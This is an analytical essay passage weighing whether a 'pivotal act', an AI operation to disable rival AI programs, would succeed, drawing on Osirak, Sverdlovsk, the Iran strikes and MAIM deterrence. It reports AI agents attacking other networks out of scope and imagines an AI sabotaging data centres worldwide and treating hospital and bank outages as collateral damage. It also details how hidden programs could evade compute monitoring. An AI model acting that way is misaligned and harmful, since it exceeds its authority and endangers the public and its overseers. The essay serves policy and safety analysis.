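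Reiter replies to Tamsett that Osirak would have given Iraq little plutonium, and that Tamsett's figure of 25 kilograms a year is three times even the Israeli estimate. Iraq began designing a secret plutonium reactor in 1985, but the project never got beyond theoretical studies, and its designers were counting on parts salvaged from Osirak. The raid did not cut Iraq off from foreign suppliers, since West German firms sold it centrifuge technology during the 1980s. Reiter adds that Iraq had not solved the problems of bomb design by 1991, and would have faced them with either plutonium or enriched uranium. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Iraq started a crash program after invading Kuwait in 1990, planning to use the reactor fuel it already had. By its own scientists' estimate, even this program could not have produced a device before the end of 1992.

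Reiter's last point also weakens the claim that the raid made things worse, at least up to 1991, because Iraq would have had no bomb that year with or without the raid. The harm would have come later. Albright estimated that the secret plants would have produced enough uranium for two bombs by 1995 and for three a year by 1997. The Gulf War, which Israel could not have foreseen in 1981, stopped them. If Saddam had invaded Kuwait a few years later, few people would now call the raid a success.

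### Other attacks on nuclear sites

Osirak is a single, disputed case. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities, though most were part of larger wars. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines such attacks, from the Allied raids on a Norwegian heavy-water plant in the Second World War to Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor site in 2007. Kreps and Fuhrmann compared each program's progress after an attack with what it would probably have achieved otherwise. They found that some attacks delayed the target's program, but they expected strikes to be of limited use in future.

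With so few cases, each verdict depends on a judgment about what would have happened without the attack, and Reiter and Tamsett disagree about that. The cases are also not a random sample. Fuhrmann and Kreps studied the period from 1941 to 2000 in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* and found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. States were more likely to strike when they expected the other side to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively. The programs they hit therefore belonged to governments that already seemed dangerous, and such governments may be the ones most likely to rebuild in secret.

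Braut-Hegghammer suggests in her brief that the result depends on how far the target's program has advanced. A state that has barely begun may find rebuilding too expensive and give up. Syria, for example, is not known to have rebuilt its reactor. A state in the middle could either give up or continue. One that has already mastered the technology loses only buildings. It keeps its experts and now has a stronger motive to finish.

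The leading AI developers are at the advanced end of that scale. They have trained staff, working methods and finished models that fit on a few disks. A start-up that rents its chips is closer to Syria's position and might close. An operation against all AI developers could therefore remove the weakest and give the strongest a reason to hide.

She also warns that a successful strike creates a false sense of security. Other governments believed that the bombing had destroyed Iraq's program, and the inspectors who arrived in 1991 were shocked by what they found. Iran has presented the same problem since the strikes of 2025, and the operators of a pivotal act would face it as soon as the act appeared to succeed.

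### Sverdlovsk and the care taken in secret programs

A secret program may also be more dangerous to its neighbors. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. Within about two years it founded Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian network of institutes and factories that expanded the forbidden work. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that the whole weapons effort employed tens of thousands of people at its height.

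On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. In a study published in *Science* in 1994, Matthew Meselson and colleagues identified 77 patients, 66 of whom died. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and livestock died farther along the same line, in villages up to 50 kilometres away. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took the hospital records. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992.

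According to Alibek, workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe, and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. He heard this from colleagues, so the details may be wrong. Because of the secrecy, doctors treated the patients without knowing what had infected them, and no outside body could order changes at the laboratory. Alibek says the military moved production to a larger plant in Kazakhstan.

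Open laboratories have accidents too. In 1978 a photographer at the University of Birmingham, in England, caught smallpox and died. A public inquiry followed, and health authorities reduced the number of laboratories in the world that kept the virus. Openness did not prevent her death, but it let other laboratories learn of the danger.

Sverdlovsk is a single accident, so it does not show how much more often secret laboratories fail than open ones. It is clearer evidence that a ban nobody can check can be enough for a weapons program to grow in secret. The Soviet program did so even though no one had bombed it and the United States had given up its own germ weapons in 1969.

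### How easily an AI program could hide

A large AI training run can be detected by its chips, which come from very few manufacturers, its heavy electricity use, and its cooling equipment. Pilz and colleagues estimated that xAI's Colossus, with its 200,000 chips, drew 300 megawatts in early 2025, as much as 250,000 households. Epoch AI finds such sites using satellite images and building permits, and estimates their power partly by counting the cooling units outside. But its public list missed more than half of the world's AI compute, even though few of the owners it missed were trying to hide. Intelligence agencies can presumably see more.

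A smaller site is much harder to pick out. At the same 1.5 kilowatts a chip, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would draw about 15 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use. Running at a third of its top speed, it would take most of a year to perform 10^26 operations, a level that only the largest training runs had passed by early 2026. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same cluster could do the equivalent of that training in about 40 days. Monitors therefore have to find smaller and smaller clusters, and a treaty that MIRI researchers drafted in 2025 would have governments monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

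Chips can also go missing before anyone installs them. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into China in 2024. The middle estimate of 140,000 chips would be enough to fill fourteen of the sites just described.

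Developers could also split a training run between several sites, though distance would slow it down because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) concluded that a company could spread an enormous run over sites thousands of kilometres apart, but only with very fast dedicated connections, which would themselves be conspicuous. Its *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that runs over ordinary connections were about a thousand times smaller than the leading ones, though they were growing faster. Reinforcement learning is easier to split, because much of the computing goes into having copies of a model attempt tasks, and the copies barely need to communicate as they work. A hidden program that began with a copy of a strong existing model could do much of its work this way.

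Governments might monitor people and chips as well as buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent verification methods, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programs. Baker and colleagues note that many of these have not yet been built or thoroughly tested. The chip-based methods also work best on registered chips, and a secret program would use unregistered ones. Former employees may be a better source of information. A secret program would need engineers, and their former colleagues would notice that they had stopped publishing and moved away.

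A superhuman AI might be better than people at finding secret programs, but an AI program that already owned its chips would have far less to hide than Iraq did in the 1980s. Iraq had to build an entire industry in secret, with thousands of workers, and the people monitoring it still missed it.

### Why hidden developers would take less care

A hidden developer cannot invite outsiders to test its models. UK government testers saw GPT-6 Astra make out-of-scope attacks that OpenAI's own evaluation had not found. A hidden developer also could not publish its methods for critics to examine, and it would not hear about most failures at other hidden laboratories.

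A secret program would also have trouble learning from its own accidents. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents partly because the two companies could talk. If a secret program's agents broke into someone else's network, its managers would have a strong reason to say nothing, as the Soviet government did about the anthrax, and the victim would keep looking for the wrong attacker.

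Fear of another attack would make all of this worse by making delay seem dangerous. If a hidden program's leaders believed there was a 5 percent chance each month that someone would find and destroy it, they would expect six months of safety testing to carry a 26 percent chance of losing the program. An open program can pause for a few weeks, as OpenAI did in August 2026, and lose only some ground to competitors. If the hidden program's leaders also think a finished superintelligence would protect them from the next attack, as Saddam thought a bomb would protect Iraq, they will want to skip the tests altogether.

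A hidden program would face less commercial pressure to rush, since it has no investors or customers waiting for a release, and it may have too few chips to move fast. Governments run some secret work carefully, with their own safety inspectors. But these inspectors answer to the people who want the project finished, and they would struggle to argue for delay in a program that had just survived an attack.

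### When displacement is still better than open racing

Displacement can be an improvement if it leaves few enough programs. Let n open programs each have a probability a of causing a catastrophe, and let an operation replace them with k hidden ones, each with a higher probability b. If the programs fail independently, the world is safer after the operation when

1 − (1 − b)^k < 1 − (1 − a)^n

When the probabilities are small, suppression lowers the total risk roughly if kb < na, where n open programs each carry risk a and k surviving hidden programs each carry risk b. Ten open programs at 5 percent each give a total risk of about 40 percent. If two hidden programs survive at 15 percent each, the total falls to about 28 percent. With four survivors it rises to about 48 percent. In this example, the operation lowers the total risk only if no more than three programs survive.

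The numbers are invented, but the formula helps explain why the Osirak raid turned out badly. Before the raid, French technicians worked at Osirak and international inspectors visited, so the chance that Iraq's program would yield a bomb was low. The raid led Iraq to replace that program with one that nobody was watching. With n and k both equal to one, any increase in the risk per program makes the world less safe. Bombing the most closely watched program is the worst case for an attacker, so the argument for attacking AI laboratories is weaker the more outside scrutiny they accept.

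The formula leaves out time, which usually favours the attacker. Hidden programs with fewer chips would take longer to reach dangerous capability, and the delay helps if others use it to make alignment work or to find the surviving programs. The formula also assumes that every hidden program eventually succeeds. If a dangerous system needs hundreds of megawatts, most of the displaced programs would never finish, and driving them into hiding would do as much good as closing them. If 15 megawatts is enough, they would finish without outside checks on their work. Which case applies depends on how much compute a superintelligence needs. No one knows that amount, and algorithmic progress lowers it during each year of delay.

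## The strikes on Iran's nuclear sites since 2025: retaliation and lost inspection

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's uranium enrichment plants, a far larger attack than the Osirak raid. Eight months later they went to war with Iran, and in late November 2026 there was still no peace agreement. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the June 2025 bombing began, and inspectors have not seen it since.

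### Twelve days in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June. The United States joined on 22 June. Its bombers struck Natanz and Fordow, an enrichment plant built inside a mountain, and its missiles hit the nuclear site at Isfahan. The bombers dropped 14 bunker-busting bombs of 15 tons each, according to Carlin's *President Trump Just Set a New Goal for the Iran War* (2026).

According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the attacks affected eight of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities: seven that held nuclear material, including three enrichment plants, and an unfinished reactor at Khondab. Thirteen others were unaffected. The remaining facility is a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day, when the bombing began, and the IAEA still does not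 know exactly where it is.

Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout the twelve days, and some hit residential areas. Its retaliation against the United States was much smaller. On 23 June it launched 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. Qatar reported that air defences stopped 13 of them and nobody was hurt, while Iran claimed six hits. A ceasefire followed within a day.

### How the damage estimates changed

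President Trump announced that the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. American officials later estimated that they had delayed Iran's program by about two years, but a leaked assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months. Israeli intelligence judged the program damaged but not destroyed. Iranian officials first called the damage superficial and then admitted that it was serious.

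There is now much less disagreement about the damage to the buildings. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iranian officials have said that the country stopped enriching uranium because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow. The remaining dispute is mostly about the uranium and whatever Iran may have hidden.

The uranium matters more than the buildings if Iran wants a bomb. Israel National News' *IAEA chief warns Iran standoff nearing breaking point* reported that the 440.9 kilograms would be enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The standard formula for enrichment work shows that about 99 percent of the effort of making weapons-grade uranium is already complete at 60 percent, so if the stock survives an attack that destroys the main plant, a small hidden one could finish the enrichment. The stock resembles a trained AI model because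 both store the results of work that took a large industrial plant, and whoever keeps them can continue with much less equipment.

### How inspectors lost track of the uranium

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing started, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

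On 9 September, in Cairo, Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for resuming inspections. Later that month the UN reimposed sanctions that it had lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal, and on 20 November, when the IAEA's board demanded information about the uranium, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that by the following February inspectors had been at least once to every undamaged site that held nuclear material, but to none of the bombed ones.

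The agency lost what it calls "continuity of knowledge". Inspectors measure nuclear material, seal it, and check it again often enough to know that nobody has removed any. Of the 440.9 kilograms, they had verified 432.9 and estimated the rest from operating records. Once the checks stop, the old figures describe only what used to be there. If a container is missing, inspectors have to work out whether the bombing destroyed it, buried it, or allowed somebody to take it. The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium within a month, but by November 2026, 17 months had passed.

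Satellites can only partly replace inspections. Early in 2026 the IAEA noticed regular traffic around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. It asked to look inside, and Iran refused. In June 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the "widespread impression" was that the stock was still near the uninspected Isfahan plant, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

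Iran refuses access on the grounds that the inspectors' findings reach the United States, which could use them to choose targets. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from the Iranian news agency ABNA, gives this argument at length. The argument is self-serving, since a government hiding uranium would say the same, but an American threat to bomb the sites again makes it hard to dismiss. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle prevents inspection and that the decision is Iran's. Both sides are partly right, because the bombing gave Iran a reason to shut the inspectors out and Iran has chosen to keep them out.

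The IAEA had lost some of its knowledge of Iran's nuclear program before the attack. Iran had kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so the agency did not know how many centrifuges Iran had. On 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing, the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Inspectors were still at Iranian sites almost daily until the bombing, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They knew the size of Iran's declared stock of highly enriched uranium to within a few kilograms.

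### The war of 2026

On 27 February 2026 the IAEA reported that Iran and the United States were negotiating and that technical talks were planned for the following week in Vienna. The next day the United States and Israel attacked. Trump has long insisted that the purpose was to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon, although he had said in 2025 that its nuclear program was obliterated. American and Israeli officials gave other reasons too, including Iran's missiles and its violent suppression of protests, so doubts about the results of the 2025 attack do not fully explain the 2026 one.

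The new strikes damaged the entrance buildings of the Natanz enrichment plant and severely damaged a heavy-water plant at Khondab. Satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor of the Bushehr nuclear power station. In June, the IAEA issued its first report since the start of the war. Al-Monitor (2026) noted that the report showed little change in what the agency knew, despite three months of fighting.

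Diplomacy has not restored inspection. By late June the two presidents had signed a memorandum that provided for IAEA supervision and required Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium, according to The Free Press Journal's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*. Iran denied agreeing to any visits to the bombed sites. In July Trump declared the ceasefire "over", and American forces struck again within hours, as RFE/RL's *US Strikes Targets In Iran Hours After Trump Vows To Hit 'Hard'* reported. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. On 13 November the agency told its members that it still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material.

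### Drones against data centres

On 1 March 2026, the second day of the war, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon's cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A third, in Bahrain, was damaged by a drone that landed nearby. Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War* reports that Amazon at first said only that "objects" had struck a data centre and caused "sparks and fire", then confirmed the next day that they were drones. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies.

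AWS divides its UAE operation into three zones so that a failure in one leaves the others running. The drones put two out of action, and banking, payment, ride-hailing and food-delivery services failed. This design protects customers well against fires and power cuts, which seldom affect two zones at once, but an attacker can choose to hit both. Amazon advised customers to back up their data and consider moving their work to other regions, according to Capacity's *Are data centres becoming targets in modern warfare*.

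Iran acknowledged that it had targeted Amazon. State media said Iran targeted the Bahrain site because it supported the American military, according to a report carried by Torre News, *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026). *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* explains that the military used AWS for purposes that included running an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude. The military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its work. The sites also served many civilian customers, and there is little evidence that Iran wanted to slow anyone's AI development. The strikes are good evidence that a state will attack computing capacity in war, but weak evidence of how it would attack a rival's AI program.

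Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres show how little it takes to interrupt one. Amazon described damage to buildings and power supply, and some flooding from firefighting. An attacker can stop a site from working without destroying any chips, but chips that survive can run again when the power returns. Customers who followed Amazon's advice carried on elsewhere. An operation against rival AI programs that had the same result would interrupt them briefly before they moved to other sites. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, points out that data centres have addresses that drones can reach.

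The operator of a pivotal act would have the same weakness. Its AI would run in data centres, and a state under attack could try to disable them before the operation was complete. If it succeeded, a working operation would become a partial one. Most AI chips are in the United States, far beyond the range of Iran's drones, but the first strikes of the war reached American-owned data centres in the Gulf. An operator could guard against this by keeping the AI's computers in its own country and spreading copies of the AI over many sites, but the copies would then be harder to supervise and shut down.

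### Retaliation that the attackers did not choose

Iran's retaliation in June 2025 did the United States almost no harm, so anyone planning a second attack could have expected the same. The second attack led to much heavier losses. Carlin counts at least 23 American service members dead by late November 2026, and by then the fighting had spread to shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, where the United States was blockading Iranian ports. In May a drone strike damaged an electrical installation at the UAE's Barakah nuclear power plant and forced the plant to use diesel generators, as Grossi told the board of the IAEA (2026).

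Iran was by far the weaker side. Trump said in November that its air force, navy and air defences were "wiped out". But Iran needed none of these to use cheap drones and sea mines, and it could choose targets that were easier to reach than American cities, as it did after Stuxnet, when it targeted banks and an oil company. The attackers chose when the war started, but they could not confine it to military sites or to the countries that had started it.

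They also could not always be sure who was attacking. CBS News' *Iran War Updates* reported that a drone killed two Italians at a military facility in Kuwait in late November, and that Iran denied responsibility. Russia was meanwhile giving Iran intelligence on American positions, according to a senior American official. A country that attacks one rival may find others helping that rival without getting involved openly enough to justify a response.

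These losses followed a war against the Iranian state, so they don't show what bombing a few nuclear plants would lead to. Iran's response to the narrower attack of June 2025 was more limited. Two episodes can't establish a rule, but they fit the idea that a target retaliates in proportion to what it expects to lose. A state that believed an AI was about to disarm it permanently would have as much at stake as Iran had in 2026, and perhaps more. The danger would be far greater if that state had nuclear weapons.

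### Deciding whether to strike again

After a partial pivotal act, the operators must decide whether to continue. Let s be the probability that a dangerous program survived, L the harm if nobody stops it, K the cost of a second attack, and e the chance that a second attack would destroy the survivor. Another attack is worthwhile when

e × s × L > K

Suppose L is 100, K is 20, and s is 30 percent. Operators who can inspect the ruins attack again only if they find a survivor. They then know where it is, so e is close to 1, and the expected loss is 0.3 × 20 = 6. Without inspection, their decision depends on their estimate of e. If they still think a second attack would succeed, e × s × L is 30, which is more than K, so they attack and lose 20, even though there is a 70 percent chance that nothing dangerous is left to hit. If they think the attack has only an even chance of finding the survivor,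 e × s × L is 15, which is less than K, so they don't attack, and the expected loss is 30. In this example, losing inspection makes the expected loss three to five times as large.

A second attack is less likely to work if the operators don't know where the survivor is, and they will be more afraid if they can't tell whether it exists. So they are under the most pressure to attack when an attack is least likely to help. Each new attack also gives any survivors another reason to hide.

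The American experience partly fits this description. In November 2026 Trump threatened to bomb Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz, but acknowledged that the United States had seen no serious activity there (UNN, *Trump named the Iranian nuclear facility that the United States will strike*, 2026). The State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. American and Israeli intelligence agencies surely know things that the IAEA doesn't, but the reward suggests that they don't know enough. Iran has cited the reward as another reason not to admit inspectors, saying the money might tempt them to spy.

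The attackers of Iran also had much better information than the operators of a pivotal act would have. Inspectors had visited the main sites for years, and Iran's declared uranium was on a list. Nobody keeps such a list of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's public catalogue already omits more than half of their computing capacity, and owners who feared another attack would make themselves harder to find.

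A superhuman AI might compensate by searching far more thoroughly than any intelligence agency, but its operators would still have only its own report to go on. In June 2025 the president who ordered the strikes claimed they had obliterated Iran's program, and a separate agency within his own government raised doubts. Operators of a pivotal act would similarly need a way to check for survivors without relying on the AI's word. If they had to build it after the attack, they would be setting up inspections among people they had just bombed.

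### The case that the strikes worked, and what would settle it

Defenders of the strikes can point to 17 months in which Iran is not known to have enriched any uranium. Grossi has told the Security Council that his agency has seen no sign of work to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, according to dpa-AFX's *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Iran had been producing material close to weapons grade, and even if it kept its whole stock, it apparently could not add to it. The delay is already longer than the few months estimated in the leaked American assessment.

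That comparison is less favourable to the strikes than it looks. The leaked figure was an estimate of the damage, and Iran may have held off rebuilding because it expected the United States to bomb any new plant. If so, much of the delay came from the threat of further attacks, which the attackers must maintain for as long as they want the delay to last. The evidence that enrichment has stopped is also weaker than some news reports imply. The Free Press Journal reported in June that Iran and the IAEA both said it had ceased, but in its formal report that month the agency said it could not verify this.

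The absence of visible repairs is stronger evidence about the old sites than about new ones. An analyst might think there is a 30 percent chance that Iran is secretly building an enrichment plant. If satellites would notice nine out of ten such projects, seeing nothing should lower that estimate to about 4 percent. If Iran builds deep underground and satellites would notice only one in ten, the estimate falls only to 28 percent. How reassuring the pictures are therefore depends on how well Iran can hide construction, which is disputed.

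Inspectors could settle much of this. Iran owes the IAEA a report on the bombed sites and the material in them, and inspectors would then have to weigh and sample the uranium. They would need to account for nearly all of it, because if 440.9 kilograms is enough for ten bombs, a missing 10 percent would be enough for one. If they found the stock intact in the Isfahan tunnels, Iran would have lost its plants to the strikes but kept their most valuable product. A large shortfall would be much worse, unless inspectors could show that the bombs had destroyed the missing uranium.

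Inspectors would also have to visit the undeclared or uninspected sites and count the surviving centrifuges. That count would be uncertain even with full access, because the gap in the workshop records goes back to 2021. Iranian purchase records and interviews with engineers could reduce that uncertainty, as similar evidence did in Iraq after 1991, when defeat in a war had forced Saddam's government to admit inspectors.

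None of this would show what Iran would have done if nobody had attacked. Its stock of enriched uranium was growing in 2025, which supports defenders of the strikes. But negotiations were under way when the war began in February 2026, and an agreement might have reduced the stock with inspectors monitoring. An estimate of the delay has to compare the strikes with that possibility as well as with unchecked enrichment, and inspectors cannot measure how the talks would have ended.

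## Sabotage between nuclear powers: how states might answer an attack on their AI programs

Iran answered the bombing of its nuclear sites with drones and sea mines, but it could not threaten American cities as Russia and China can. An American operation to stop every rival AI program would target both countries, and anyone else's would mainly target the United States, which has most of the world's AI chips. Two documents deal directly with sabotage between such states. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states will sabotage each other's attempts to dominate through AI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that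 the United States rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing AGI.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it after a surprise attack. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

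Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the argument that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone builds a system that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. A government with that fear would rather attack the rival's data centres, or the power stations that supply them, than wait.

The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguishes the claim that MAIM already describes the world from the claim that governments should deliberately strengthen this arrangement. The argument for the first claim is that the largest training runs need big, visible sites, which any one rival could shut down. Someone could accept that states can sabotage each other's AI programs and still think it unwise to build a policy on that ability.

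Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a ladder of increasingly severe attacks but say much less about how the target would respond at each step. The responses in this table are therefore inferred from how governments have behaved in other disputes.

| Step | What the target would notice | Plausible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Usually nothing, occasionally a stolen file or a recruited employee | Arrests, expulsions, tighter security |
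| Covert sabotage | Spoiled training runs and faults that look like accidents | A hunt for the culprit, then sabotage in return |
| Open cyberattack | Power or cooling failures, perhaps in nearby towns too | Sanctions, cyberattacks on the attacker's data centres |
| Physical attack on data centres | Wrecked buildings and dead employees | Strikes on the attacker's data centres or bases |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on targets unrelated to AI | War |

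The escalation ladder limits a conflict only if the target responds proportionately to each step, and nothing obliges it to. A government that finds saboteurs in its most important laboratory might respond with missiles, especially if it suspects there are others it hasn't found.

A pivotal act also does not fit the escalation ladder well. A state that wants to slow one rival can start with a small attack, wait for the reaction and decide whether to go further. An operation meant to stop every rival cannot wait, so it would reach the level of an open cyberattack or a physical attack within hours, leaving neither side a pause in which to signal that it wanted to stop.

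### What Stokes recommends

Stokes assumes a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive. He follows the rivalry between the United States and China through four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is about to achieve it, only one has it, and both have it. He adds that the phases may blur together if nobody can tell when AGI has emerged.

The summary of his report recommends an exercise on intervention but does not recommend an attack. Stokes was more explicit at an online event, where he said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against China, including state-backed espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres. He also wants the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets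 it first, to track the inputs that AGI needs, and to set up diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI.

His recommendations do not include a separate exercise on how China would respond to an American attack, or on how the United States should respond if China attacked American laboratories. An exercise that ended once the Chinese data centres were disabled would cover the easier half of the problem, because an attacker can plan its own strike in detail but has to guess how the other side will respond.

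Stokes also argues that a state with AGI would not automatically become dominant, though MAIM depends on leaders believing that it would. In his view, the state would still have to find valuable uses for the technology that cost less than the alternatives, and sometimes it would fail. If he is right, a government that falls behind has time to catch up, and the case for bombing a nuclear power's data centres is much weaker.

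### Whether the threat would work

thezvi argues that deterrence requires everyone to be confident that another major power takes superintelligence seriously, would act to stop a bid for it, and would either succeed or escalate to total war. He doubts that governments would reach this point in time. They might not recognise a dangerous project, or might recognise it and not dare to act. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it, and a nuclear weapon is much easier to define than a superintelligence.

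He also doubts that the attacks would stay limited or achieve much. Launching missiles at many data centres would probably start a full-scale war. Sabotage by insiders might get harder as AI systems take over more of the work and check it for errors, and hacking would get harder once everyone took defence seriously. The MAIM paper predicts that a well-resourced effort would delay a project by months, but thezvi is not sure it would, or how much a few months would matter. Destroying even half of a rival's compute might gain only a few months.

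A further weakness is that rival programs are hard to observe, because better algorithms let smaller, less visible sites do the same work. A state that concentrates on the largest sites may miss the dangerous project or bomb a harmless one. To get better evidence, it has to place spies inside the rival's laboratories, which the rival may see as preparation for an attack.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that the arrangement would be unstable if governments left it alone, and class it among the "wicked problems", which have no final solution. They propose that states agree on a clear ladder of escalation, build data centres far from cities, distinguish acceptable projects from destabilising ones, and allow inspections that use AI. These measures would help keep an attack small, but they would also make each participating government's most valuable sites easier to find and hit, so the governments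 that cooperated would be the most exposed. As thezvi notes, a state gains a great deal from secrecy and from breaking such deals, and some states have hidden military targets among civilians.

The game theory in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* also favours sabotage. The paper begins with a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage.

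Invented numbers show how this works and when it stops working. Let each side get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage, while a side that sabotages a cooperating rival gets 5 and the rival gets 0. Sabotage pays more in either case, because 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. If the two sides expect to meet again, each can threaten to answer sabotage with sabotage from then on. Cooperation then lasts as long as

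w ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

where w is the probability of another round. Arms control between the superpowers relied on both of them expecting many more rounds. A pivotal act is supposed to be the last round. If one side believes that the other could soon carry one out, w falls towards zero and the threat of later punishment stops working. RAND's author extends the model to repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" and preemptive strikes, which are the features that matter most here.

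### Why a plan known in advance invites an early strike

Suppose a government learns that a foreign laboratory is six months from being able to shut down every other AI program in the world. The laboratory promises to act only against dangerous AI and to harm nobody. The government might believe the current managers, but they could be replaced, the host state could take over the laboratory, and the AI may have goals of its own. Whoever controls the system in six months could break the promise, and by then nobody would be able to punish them. Like other declining powers before it, the government therefore has a reason to fight early, while it still can.

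The size of the risk it should accept depends on how it ranks the outcomes. Let keeping its present position be worth 1, permanent subordination 0, and nuclear war −N. A strike on the laboratory causes a nuclear war with probability r. If it doesn't, it stops the project with probability s. If the government is sure that waiting means subordination, striking is better when (1 − r)s − rN is above zero, which means

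r < s / (s + N)

With an even chance of stopping the project (s = 0.5), the government would accept a 33 percent risk of nuclear war if N = 1, and just under 5 percent if N = 10. Both figures are alarming in a dispute that could involve several such decisions. They fall quickly if the government doubts that the project will succeed or thinks it could live with the result, so Stokes's scepticism about dominance matters.

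Governments have usually been more cautious than this calculation implies. The Soviet Union and the United States each considered attacking China's nuclear program in the 1960s, and neither did. In thezvi's view, such strikes are rare even when they would make strategic sense. But the same calculation can push a government towards actions short of a missile attack, such as recruiting the laboratory's staff, hacking its computers or cutting off its chips. Any of these could expose the plan further or hurry the operator into acting with a less tested AI.

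The uncertainty before anyone has AGI may be the most dangerous part of the race. In a paper for RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that rivals are likely to miscalculate while nobody knows who is ahead, so getting to AGI faster could make relations more stable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reach the opposite conclusion in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They argue that because AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, two governments can form different views of the balance of power and go to war, each expecting to win. They also expect a race to weaken safety practices, which could lead to a loss of control over the AI. Kreps's argument fits a world in which AGI clearly arrives and both sides get it. A country that expects the winner to use AGI to disarm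 everyone else has little reason to be reassured by it.

An operator therefore has two bad options. Announcing its plan gives its rivals a deadline to act, and keeping it secret means they will not know what is happening when the attack begins.

### An exposed attempt, hour by hour

Suppose a company in one nuclear state sends its AI against every large data centre abroad, and the operation starts to go wrong. Cooling pumps stop at night at four data centres in another nuclear state. Engineers suspect a faulty update and call the maintenance contractor.

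Within an hour, eleven sites belonging to three companies have failed, and nobody still thinks it was an accident. Parts of the public network are also down because the AI has cut connections to stop the companies from copying their models elsewhere. Hospitals and banks that rent computing from these companies lose their systems, and so does a military office that manages fuel supplies. The AI regards these outages as collateral damage, but they match what an air force commander would expect to see at the start of a war.

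In the second hour, a security team finds hostile code at one site. The team can see what the code does there, but it doesn't know who sent it or where else it is running. OpenAI needed nine days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. In February 1998, during a US confrontation with Iraq, intruders broke into hundreds of American military and government computers, and some officials suspected Iraq. Investigators eventually traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young man in Israel.

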